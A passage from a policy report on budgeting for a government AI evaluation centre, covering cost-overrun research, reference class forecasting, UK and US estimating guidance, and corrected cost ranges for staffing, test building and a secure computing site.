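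The sample probably makes IT projects look better than they are. Only 29 of the 367 companies contacted agreed to share data, and those with good track records may have been more willing. The data also leave out cancelled projects.

### What the critics dispute

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked the 2002 transport study and its conclusion that low estimates come from delusion or deception. They consider the choice between error and lying a false one that ignores how governments plan and buy large projects. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied point by point in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*.

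Much of the argument is about the baseline, the estimate against which the final cost is compared. Suppose a government approves a road at £100 million, signs contracts for £130 million and finally pays £143 million. The overrun is 43% against the estimate at approval but 10% against the contract price. The critics prefer the contract price because designs are immature when a government approves a project, so an earlier baseline can inflate the overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree that the contract price is the right baseline for judging builders, but they use the estimate at approval because they want to know whether the people who approved the project had accurate information.

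Both baselines are legitimate, but overruns measured from different baselines aren't comparable. For anyone asking a legislature for money, the estimate when the decision to build is made is the more relevant baseline, because the legislature bases its decision on that figure.

The critics also say that the 258 projects do not represent transport projects in general. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede this and point out that the original study included the same caveat. They argue that the true overruns are probably larger, because well-run projects keep better records and managers of failed projects have reasons to withhold theirs. That is plausible, but the sample could also overstate overruns if auditors and academics prefer to study notorious failures. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also stress that the results are statistically significant and that later samples of 806 and 2,062 projects confirmed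 them. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct bias in how projects are selected.

Australian evidence supports the claim that overruns are common, but it doesn't establish their typical size. In an earlier study of 58 Australian projects, Love himself had found overruns in 95%, even when measured from the contract. The critics cite the Grattan Institute, a think tank, which concluded that most Australian projects finish close to their announced costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the institute lacked early cost data for 68% of projects and assumed those projects had no early overruns. Of the 51 projects whose data the institute collected by hand, 65% went over budget, by 52% on average. Overruns in Flyvbjerg's own data were more frequent but smaller on average.

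Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui continued the dispute in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (2019). They argued that the evidence for the planning fallacy in transport depends on flawed methods and that researchers had become too eager to explain everything by it. Flyvbjerg, Ansar, Budzier and their co-authors complained in *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era* (2019) that the critics had not answered the statistical objections.

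Flyvbjerg and his supporters argue more convincingly than their critics about whether large projects tend to exceed the budgets that governments approve. The critics have a stronger case about the causes. An overrun shows that the estimate was too low for what the government finally built, but it doesn't show what the estimator was thinking or whether the plan had changed.

### Reference class forecasting

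A planner can correct an estimate without settling that argument. Reference class forecasting adjusts it by the recorded errors of past estimates for similar projects, whatever caused them. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, presented the first practical use of the method, for the costs of large transport projects. It has three steps:

1. Collect past projects of the same kind, with their original estimates and final costs. Practitioners usually want at least 20 or 30.
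2. Calculate the ratio of actual to estimated cost for each and put the ratios in order.
3. Choose an acceptable risk of exceeding the budget and multiply the new estimate by the matching ratio.

Suppose a city's staff expect a new records system to cost £10 million. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume there are only ten past projects to compare it with, and that they cost 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 and 3.0 times their estimates.

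| Aim | Ratio | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for at least half of such projects (P50) | 1.2 | £12 million |
| Enough for eight in ten (P80) | 1.5 | £15 million |
| Enough for nine in ten (P90) | 1.8 | £18 million |

The mean ratio is 1.4, which would give a budget of £14 million, but the mean would be 1.2 without the one project that tripled in cost. The high percentiles are also unreliable with so few projects, since one different result could move the P90 from £18 million to £30 million.

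The planners of Edinburgh's tram line stopped allowing for optimism when they updated their cost estimate. In 2005 the estimate included 24% for risk and optimism. By 2007 they were adding only 15% to construction-period costs, for risks they had identified and simulated. They gave the resulting £498 million a 90% chance of being enough. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg 2004), prepared for the UK transport department, had already recommended adding 40% to rail estimates for a 50% chance of staying within budget and 57% for an 80% chance.

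Those additions would have raised the tram's £449 million base estimate to about £629 million and £705 million. The city opened a shortened line in 2014 at a cost of about £776 million. Reference class forecasting would have been much closer, though still too low. One project can't validate a method, but this case shows why a detailed risk simulation is not a substitute for past results. Planners choose the simulation's risks and probabilities, so its results can be precise and still reflect their optimism.

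The method's main weakness is the choice of class. A tram might belong with railways, with city street works, or only with other trams, and each choice gives a different estimate. Planners who want a low figure can pick a class that produces one, or argue that their project is less risky than others in its class. An unprecedented project may have no good class. A larger budget can also lead to higher spending, because contractors and managers who know extra money is available have less reason to save it.

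### What the British and American guides recommend

*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising spending proposals, requires departments to adjust explicitly for optimism bias by raising their estimates of cost and duration and lowering their estimates of benefits. Departments should base the size of the adjustment on their own record of forecast errors, or on similar proposals by similar bodies. They should use generic percentages only if they lack such evidence.

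Those percentages are in HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, which the Treasury published in its current form in 2013.

| Type of project | Addition to capital cost | Addition to duration of works |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 2–24% | 1–4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 4–51% | 2–39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3–44% | 1–20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 6–66% | 3–25% |
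| Equipment and development, including software | 10–200% | 10–54% |
| Outsourcing | 0–41%, on operating cost | – |

An appraiser starts from the upper figure and reduces it as the project team deals with the causes of past overruns. In the Treasury's example, a specialist hospital has an estimated capital cost of £100 million, which becomes £151 million after adding 51%. The team then chooses experienced contractors and a proven design, improves the business case and checks the site. These measures remove about 24% of the adjustment, lowering it from 51% to 39%. The new total is about £140 million, including £0.9 million for the measures. By the time the hospital signs the main contract, the adjustment should ideally be down to 4%.

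The upper figures are mostly average overruns, not worst cases. They come from the *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002), which the Treasury commissioned from the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald. The review looked at 80 projects and found enough information on 50, each costing more than £40 million. Among conventionally financed projects, capital costs exceeded the estimates by 47% on average, and works took 17% longer than planned. People involved in the projects most often blamed inadequate business cases, which did not define what the project needed to deliver.

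The fifty projects were divided among six types, so each type had few projects. The average overrun for equipment and development was 214%, which the guidance rounds to 200%, and Mott MacDonald acknowledged that a single project had greatly affected it. The median overrun in the much larger IT sample is zero. A department that tripled every software budget would therefore be budgeting for a rare, extreme overrun on every project.

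The study also illustrates the dispute over baselines. Privately financed projects exceeded their estimates by 1%, against 47% for conventional ones. Mott MacDonald credits private finance with clearer requirements and a better division of risks. But it measured overruns on private projects from the full business case and on conventional ones from an earlier stage, when less of the design was complete. Because the baselines differ, the two figures don't show how much private finance reduced overruns.

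The guidance is weakest on operating costs. Mott MacDonald had operating data for very few projects and could recommend a range only for outsourcing, such as maintenance or computer support. For everything else, the Treasury tells appraisers to calculate how far operating costs could rise before the proposal stopped being worthwhile, and to judge how likely such a rise is.

*The Green Book* also says that a department should estimate the reserve it may need, but normally should not give that reserve to the project in advance. This reduces the danger that managers will spend the money simply because they have it. The UK's National Audit Office (NAO) has nevertheless found that over-optimism persists in government projects. It lists complexity and an organisation's culture of challenge among the factors, and a percentage adjustment from a manual does little good if nobody in the department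 feels able to question a project the minister favours.

The American counterpart is the cost guide of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The current edition dates from March 2020. GAO's *Cost Estimating Methods* describes three common ways to estimate costs, each with its own likely errors.

| Method | How it works | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
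| Analogy | Takes the cost of a similar programme and adjusts for differences | The programme may be less similar than it looks, and the adjustments are often guesses |
| Engineering build-up | Prices every piece of work separately and adds up the prices | It leaves out tasks that nobody has thought of |
| Parametric | Uses a statistical relationship between cost and a quantity such as weight or floor area | The relationship may not hold for a new technology or an unusual size |

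Engineering build-up is GAO's name for a bottom-up estimate. A parametric estimate resembles an analogy with many past cases instead of one. For example, an estimator with the costs and floor areas of 30 laboratories could fit a line through them:

cost = fixed amount + cost per square metre × floor area

The spread of the 30 laboratories around the line would also show how far off the prediction might be, which a comparison with a single laboratory can't do.

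GAO says the right estimating method depends on how far a programme has advanced. Early on, estimators have little detail to work from, and the programme may not yet have any costs of its own. Once production has begun, they can use actual costs from the development phase. A first estimate should therefore not stay in use for years after better data become available.

The British percentages used to correct estimates come from past projects, so they can account for problems the planners haven't thought of. GAO's guide relies more on analysing the programme's own risks, which suits a project without close precedents but depends on the planners' judgement. An estimator can use both, as long as the adjustment for past errors doesn't include risks already counted in the risk analysis.

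### When public bodies spend too little

A public body can also have more money in a year than it can spend. If a new office receives £20 million for 100 staff at £200,000 each, but they join at an even pace through the year, it will employ an average of 50 and spend only £10 million. Security checks, competitive tenders and late deliveries can also delay spending. They may be why NIST's AI programme left a quarter of its fiscal 2025 money uncommitted, although this explanation does not appear in its budget papers.

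Underspending of this kind only postpones the cost, because the work still has to be done. A body can underspend every year and still overrun in total. If a four-year project has a budget of £25 million a year but spends only £15 million in the first, it will seem to be £10 million under budget. If the delay means that it takes six years and costs £120 million, it will have overrun its original £100 million budget by 20%.

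An underspend can also be unrelated to the pace of work. The UK's science department, DSIT, spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024–25, according to NAO's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025). That equals about 5% of the £14.2 billion that the department and its agencies spent.

| Part of the budget | Underspend |
|---|---|
| Day-to-day spending within fixed limits | £170.6 million |
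| Capital spending within fixed limits | £110.3 million |
| Day-to-day spending that is hard to predict | £295.7 million |
| Capital spending that is hard to predict | £158.8 million |

The two categories that are hard to predict, for which the Treasury sets new limits each year, made up 62% of the total. The largest cause was a change in exchange rates, which affected payments in foreign currencies. Changes in the value of investments also contributed, as did accounting entries such as depreciation. The NAO does not mention slow recruitment or purchasing as a cause, and the figures cover the whole department, with no separate amount for AISI. They are therefore not evidence that DSIT or AISI had more money than it could use.

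An outsider needs to see vacancies, delayed contracts and the amounts carried into the next year to tell whether a body can't spend its budget. If vacancies and delayed contracts are holding back spending, raising the first year's budget to allow for optimistic cost estimates will only increase the unspent sum. The government would do better to provide the money later, when the staff and equipment have arrived, and to keep the allowance for overruns in reserve.

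## Which method to trust, and how to correct it

Nobody has tested the two methods on an AI evaluation body, because no such body has published both an early cost estimate and its actual costs. The closest evidence comes from software development, where teams estimate how much work a project will take and soon learn how much it took.

### Experiments that compare the methods

Jørgensen (2004), in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, paid a large consultancy in Norway for the time of seven teams, each with an experienced project manager and one or two developers. Each team estimated two real projects it knew nothing about, one bottom-up, by listing activities and adding up their hours, and the other by analogy, by comparing the whole project with earlier ones. The company knew that the projects had taken 1,340 and 766 hours.

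| Project | Average error, bottom-up | Average error, by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,340 hours | 23% | 45% |
| 766 hours | 31% | 55% |

Analogy produced some of the best estimates and most of the worst, depending on whether a team remembered a similar project and how long it had taken. The two teams that did were both off by only 12%. The other five found no similar project or couldn't recall its hours, and their errors averaged 67%.

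Seven teams are too few to prove that one method is better, and Jørgensen did not test the differences for statistical significance. The teams were also used to working bottom-up and had 90 minutes for it, compared with 60 for analogy. Both methods gave estimates that were too high on average, so forgetting an activity, which lowers an estimate, could have made the bottom-up figures more accurate. In public projects, where estimates tend to be too low, the same mistake would make the estimates less accurate.

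Earlier studies disagree. A master's thesis by Moløkken, cited by Jørgensen, found that professionals who estimated bottom-up were more over-optimistic. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, Connolly and Dean (1997) ran two experiments with advanced programming students, and splitting the work into subtasks improved accuracy in only one.

The studies agree more closely that people give ranges that are too narrow. Jørgensen's teams were on average 86% confident that the true figure lay between their minimum and maximum, but it did so only 43% of the time, whichever method they used. In Connolly and Dean's experiments, almost half the actual times fell in the outermost 1% tails of the students' ranges. Neither splitting up the work nor training in estimation helped, but pressing the students for generous upper and lower limits did. An evaluation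 body should therefore distrust the range around any estimate unless that range comes from the recorded errors of earlier estimates.

### Whether a longer list gives a better estimate

Bottom-up estimators write down every task, hoping not to forget any. Kruger and Evans (2004) tested a version of this idea by asking people how many days they would need for their Christmas shopping, after having some of them list everyone they planned to buy for. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, 2014) reports that those who made the list gave longer estimates. Kruger and Evans consistently found that such lists reduced underestimation.

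But people already underestimated all of these tasks, so any method that produced bigger numbers would have looked like an improvement. *Bigger Not Better* (Peetz, Buehler and colleagues, 2015) tested whether listing the parts makes predictions more accurate or only larger. People predicted their own spending, sometimes for periods where they usually guess too low and sometimes for occasions where they guess fairly well. The groups differed only in whether they listed their expenses before or after predicting the total.

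| What people predicted | Average prediction without a list first | Average prediction after listing expenses |
|---|---|---|
| A week (first study) | 36% too low | 2% too low |
| A week (later study) | 25% too low | 1% too low |
| A weekend | 19% too low | 49% too high |
| A vacation | 15% too low | 21% too high |
| A single event | 6% too low | 31% too high |

Listing expenses raised every prediction, including those that weren't too low. The lists were inaccurate even when the totals were right. In the first study, people had foreseen only about half of the purchases they went on to make, so listed expenses that never happened must have offset the ones they missed. Similarly, a centre could spend exactly $84 million and still have needed quite different staff from those in its estimate.

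The choice of steps to list also affects the estimate. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 Italian students how long it would take to format a document. Students whose instructions mentioned quick steps, such as adding italics, gave lower estimates than students whose instructions mentioned no steps. Those whose instructions mentioned slow steps, such as inserting phonetic symbols, gave the highest estimates. A list of an evaluator's routine jobs could likewise make the whole evaluation look easy.

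Lists may also help less with budgets that cover several years. *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* (Moher, 2012) found in five studies that breaking a task into steps changed estimates less when the task was far in the future. *Unpacking Planning Fallacy* (Huang, 2021), a smaller survey of online workers, found that breaking tasks into steps did not reduce the planning fallacy. These experiments are mostly about errands and homework, which people plan alone and without records. They give a reason to doubt that a detailed task list is enough to correct an optimistic estimate, but they don't show what percentage to correct a government budget by.

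### What each method has to assume

A bottom-up estimate is accurate if the list of tasks is complete, the estimator can judge each task better than the whole, and the errors in different tasks partly cancel. The prospect of errors cancelling is the method's main attraction. If ten tasks of equal size each have an independent error of about 30%, the error in their total is only about 30% ÷ √10, or 9%.

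Errors with a common cause don't cancel. The Institute for Progress used one salary and one multiplier for everybody, so a mistake in either affects the whole budget. The first assumption can also fail in only one direction, because forgetting a task always makes the estimate too low. Before July 2026, few people would have listed nine weeks of rebuilding containment among AISI's tasks. In the Zero Energy example, that work cost $350,000, while building the range and testing the first model cost $417,000, so an estimator who left out the rebuilding but priced everything else correctly would have missed almost half of the total.

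An estimate by analogy includes such surprises, but it relies on different assumptions: that the peer does the same work, that its budget reflects what that work needs, and that the estimator knows how cost changes with size. AISI meets the first fairly well. The second is doubtful, because an American centre that copied AISI's budget would also copy the British Treasury's spending limits and Britain's choices about which risks to cover. The third matters because scaling the budget the wrong way can turn $92 million into $850 million.

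Jørgensen's results suggest that analogy should be trusted only when the estimator knows of a closely matching project and what it cost. AISI is a close match, but its cost is only partly known because it doesn't publish how it divides its money between testing and research. Two of Jørgensen's teams also found a similar project but couldn't recall how many hours it took, and their estimates were off by 60% and 109%.

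For an American centre, the bottom-up estimate is therefore the better starting point. It lists the centre's duties and their costs, so Congress can see how much removing a duty would save. AISI's record is most useful for finding what that list omits and for checking figures such as cost per technical employee. If AISI published its spending by activity, analogy would become the better method for the work that the two bodies share.

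### Why agreement between the two proves little

The Institute for Progress's figure of $84 million falls within the $70–154 million range that AISI's budget implies. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two methods were independent, because the institute had checked its staffing against AISI's.

The loss can be put into numbers. If two estimates each have a typical error of *σ*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the error of their average is:

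*σ* × √((1 + *r*) ÷ 2)

If two estimates each had a typical error of 30% and their errors were independent, their average would typically be off by about 21%. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the average would be off by about 28%, so the second estimate would barely improve accuracy. Nobody knows the true correlation here.

An earlier number can influence an estimate even if nobody deliberately copies it. One of Jørgensen's teams began its bottom-up estimate with a gut feeling that the smaller project would take more than 2,000 hours. The team never mentioned that figure again, but its final estimate was 1,168 hours for a project that took 766, and both members still thought the estimate was too low. The administration's $27 million request may have similarly influenced the institute's $26 million version of the centre, because the request was already public when the institute published.

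An independent check would need two teams with different information. One would get a written specification of the models, risks, deadlines and level of credibility, and would estimate the cost from the tasks involved without seeing any other body's budget or headcount. The other would get the spending and output of AISI and similar bodies, but no task list. Each team would submit its figures before seeing the other's. They would then compare quantities such as staff per model tested, because their totals can match even when the estimates contain opposite mistakes.

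An easier check is to apply the bottom-up method to a body whose budget is already known. AISI appears to test about a dozen models a year. At 3.2 FTE per full evaluation, that would take 38 people, and rebuilding six suites a year at the effort assumed earlier would take another 20. AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The remaining 40 or so may do research, or the method may greatly underestimate the staff needed for testing. We can't tell which until AISI says how many of its staff do research.

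### Which past overruns are relevant

A railway that costs 45% more than planned usually gets the extra money, because a half-built railway is useless. An evaluation body with a fixed appropriation usually has to stay within it, so if its estimate was too low, it tests fewer models, or tests them later or less thoroughly. Its accounts can still show no overrun, because it cut the work to fit the budget.

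Underestimating the work can reduce output by a larger percentage than the original error. The invented body has 72 staff and plans 20 full tests and 40 partial tests a year. If tests and new suites both take 30% more work than planned, management and security still need their 15 people, and the suites still have to be ready before anyone can use them. The remaining staff time is enough for about 13 full tests and 26 partial ones, 36% less testing than planned.

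New public laboratories and inspectorates would be a better reference class for this kind of error than roads and railways, whose records reveal little about it. The comparison would be between the output they promised for a given budget and what they delivered, but nobody seems to have compiled it. Until somebody does, studies of software effort are a reasonable substitute for estimating staff hours, since reading transcripts and building tests are also skilled work of uncertain length.

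The overrun records are much more relevant to what the body builds. A cyber range is a software project with some hardware. A secure computing site combines a special building with new security technology, and its sponsors will ask for funding before the design is finished.

Even a well-chosen reference class has limits. *Planning for the planning fallacy* points out that published corrections are specific to certain institutions and kinds of project, and that they can change behaviour. A contractor who expects the client to add 25% can bid 20% below their honest estimate. The client's correction then only restores that estimate, leaving no allowance for the optimism in it.

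### Correcting the $84 million

The correction below divides the Institute for Progress's estimate into payroll, test building and computing. The institute gave 70 people to developing evaluations and standards. Assume that half of them build tests and that all the money for contracts and grants supports that work. Each part then gets its own range:

- **Payroll.** The low figure removes the 10% for "other overhead", which the institute may have counted twice. The high figure adds 26%, the average bottom-up error of Jørgensen's seven teams. Their errors went both ways, but this one goes only upward, on the assumption that forgotten tasks are the main danger.
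- **Test building.** The low figure again removes the overhead and otherwise keeps the estimate, since the median IT project cost what its planners expected. The high figure doubles it, a level that 11% of IT projects exceeded.
- **Computing.** Both figures assume 12 models a year and a suite of 50 long cyber tasks. The low one uses runs as long as Zero Energy's. The high one uses runs of 500 million tokens and adds one large search for jailbreaks.

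| Part | Institute's estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll and overhead, 149 people | $57.6 million | $52.4 million | $72.6 million |
| Test building, 35 people and contracts | $20.6 million | $19.4 million | $41.3 million |
| Computing | $5.7 million | $1.0 million | $9.0 million |
| Total (rounded) | $84 million | $73 million | $123 million |

The total would reach $123 million only if all three parts went badly at once. If their errors are unrelated, a standard approximation gives a narrower range of about $77 million to $110 million. But the errors may well be related, since an estimator who is too optimistic about one part is probably too optimistic about the others.

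The cost could land much further above $84 million than below it. Test building accounts for more than half of the upward risk but only a quarter of the budget. Computing matters little unless the body hosts models itself or runs a large jailbreak search on every model. Twelve such searches would cost $25 million.

### Correcting the cost of a secure site

The Federation of American Scientists puts the set-up cost of CAISI+ at $155–275 million. There are no past sites of this kind, so an estimator has to use other kinds of projects as the reference class, and the result depends heavily on which projects they choose.

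| Reference class | Correction | Set-up cost |
|---|---|---|
| IT projects, median | None | $155–275 million |
| Non-standard buildings, upper Treasury figure | +51% | $234–415 million |
| IT projects, level that one in nine exceeded | +100% | $310–550 million |
| Equipment and development, upper Treasury figure | +200% | $465–825 million |

The median for IT is too low, since most of those projects used technology that already worked. The 200% figure depends too heavily on one project to set a first budget. Non-standard buildings are the most reasonable starting point. Since the site also needs security that no data centre has achieved, the government should prepare for the cost to double, but keep the second half of the increase in reserve. A site planned at $200 million would then have a budget of $302 million, and the Treasury Department or Congress would know that the cost might reach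 $400 million.

This correction also matters for the testing budget. If the site overran by 51% and Congress refused to cover the difference, the $102 million shortfall would exceed the equipped centre's annual budget. Funding the site separately would protect the money for evaluations from an overrun. Building in stages, as the federation suggests, would also let the government see some actual costs before committing to the rest.

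### What empty posts do to output

Suppose the centre gets its $84 million but 30% of its posts are vacant. NIST allows for 25% in the first year of its planned expansion, so the assumed 30% would be severe for an established centre but not for a new one competing with AI companies for staff.

The number of people who monitor AI progress and run evaluations would fall from 39 to 27. How many models they could fully evaluate depends on what happens to their other duties, such as working with intelligence agencies.

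| How the group uses its time | Models a year, fully staffed | Models a year, 30% vacant |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations only | 12 | 8 or 9 |
| Half on other duties, which shrink in proportion | 6 | 4 |
| Half on other duties, which stay the same size | 6 | 2 |

The last row may be the most realistic, because a minister or intelligence agency that wants a briefing will notice if it doesn't arrive, whereas outsiders may never learn that a test didn't happen.

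Empty posts would also delay results. In the earlier queueing example, a team of 45 delivered results an average of 2.8 weeks after a model arrived. With 30% of its posts empty, the same team would take about 9.5 weeks, longer than the roughly five weeks OpenAI gave its outside testers with GPT-5.6.

Across the whole centre, 55 empty posts would leave almost $15 million of pay and benefits unspent. A budget committee could conclude that the centre had too much money, even though it was testing only a third of the models it had promised to test. A realistic estimate would lower the promised number of evaluations for the first years and set aside some of the unspent pay for contractors.

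### Whether the estimators want a bigger number

The best-known estimates come from organisations that want CAISI to grow. They may overstate what it needs, and the Institute for Progress compares its figure with things that make it look small, such as the price of a fighter jet. The counterargument is that sponsors who want approval usually understate costs, so the true figure should be higher, if anything.

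Both can be right, because they concern different quantities. Somebody who wants a larger centre has a reason to list more tasks, and then to price each one low so that the whole programme looks like a bargain. The temptation to add tasks is probably stronger for an annual budget, which Congress can cut the next year, while the temptation to price low is stronger for a secure site, which is hard to abandon half-built.

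The corrections above deal only with price. They can't show whether the government needs 70 people to develop evaluations and standards, and adding a percentage for optimism to an inflated list would inflate the estimate further. A padded list can be corrected by requiring the estimator to rank the tasks and say which they would cut at half the budget. The institute partly did this when it priced a limited centre at $26 million and described what it would leave out. A reviewer with no stake in the result could ask the same of each workstream, and ask AISI's staff which of their own tasks they would drop.

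### A procedure for the next estimate

AcaWiki's *What we do and don't know about software development effort estimation* lists practices likely to make estimates more accurate. These include checklists tailored to the organisation, ranges based on past estimation errors, and group estimates in which members first work independently. An evaluation body could adapt them as follows.

1. Write down the output: how many models, which risks, what level of credibility, and how soon after a model arrives. Rank the tasks by importance.
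2. Have one team estimate from tasks and another from similar bodies, without contact. Neither should know what the minister or the sponsor hopes to hear.
3. Check the task list against things that earlier estimates left out, especially slow and unusual ones: containment after an incident, replacing a suite that models have beaten, reading transcripts, training newcomers, and help borrowed from other agencies.
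4. Ask for generous low and high figures for each task, then widen them if past ranges were too narrow.
5. Compare the two estimates item by item and look for the cause of each large difference. Average them only if no cause turns up.
6. Correct payroll, computing and building separately. Name the reference class for each and show the result with at least one other class. Keep the reserve outside the body's own budget.
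7. Convert the money into tests and waiting times at two or three vacancy rates, and publish those figures beside the total.
8. Repeat the estimate every year, and sooner if testing methods change.

The last step needs records that few bodies seem to keep. The most important is the original estimate, with its assumptions, saved so that nobody can revise it later. The body should also log the hours each task took, by model and risk, including those of borrowed staff. For each model, it should record the dates of arrival, first test and result, the tokens used, and any planned tests it dropped. For each suite, it should record what the suite cost to build and when it stopped being useful. It should also record how long each post stayed empty and why.

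A body that ran five tests on each of a dozen models in a year would have 60 comparisons of planned and actual hours, enough to replace the borrowed software figures with its own. A single government has too few ranges and secure sites to do the same for them, so governments would have to pool their records. They could do this without revealing anything about how the tests work.
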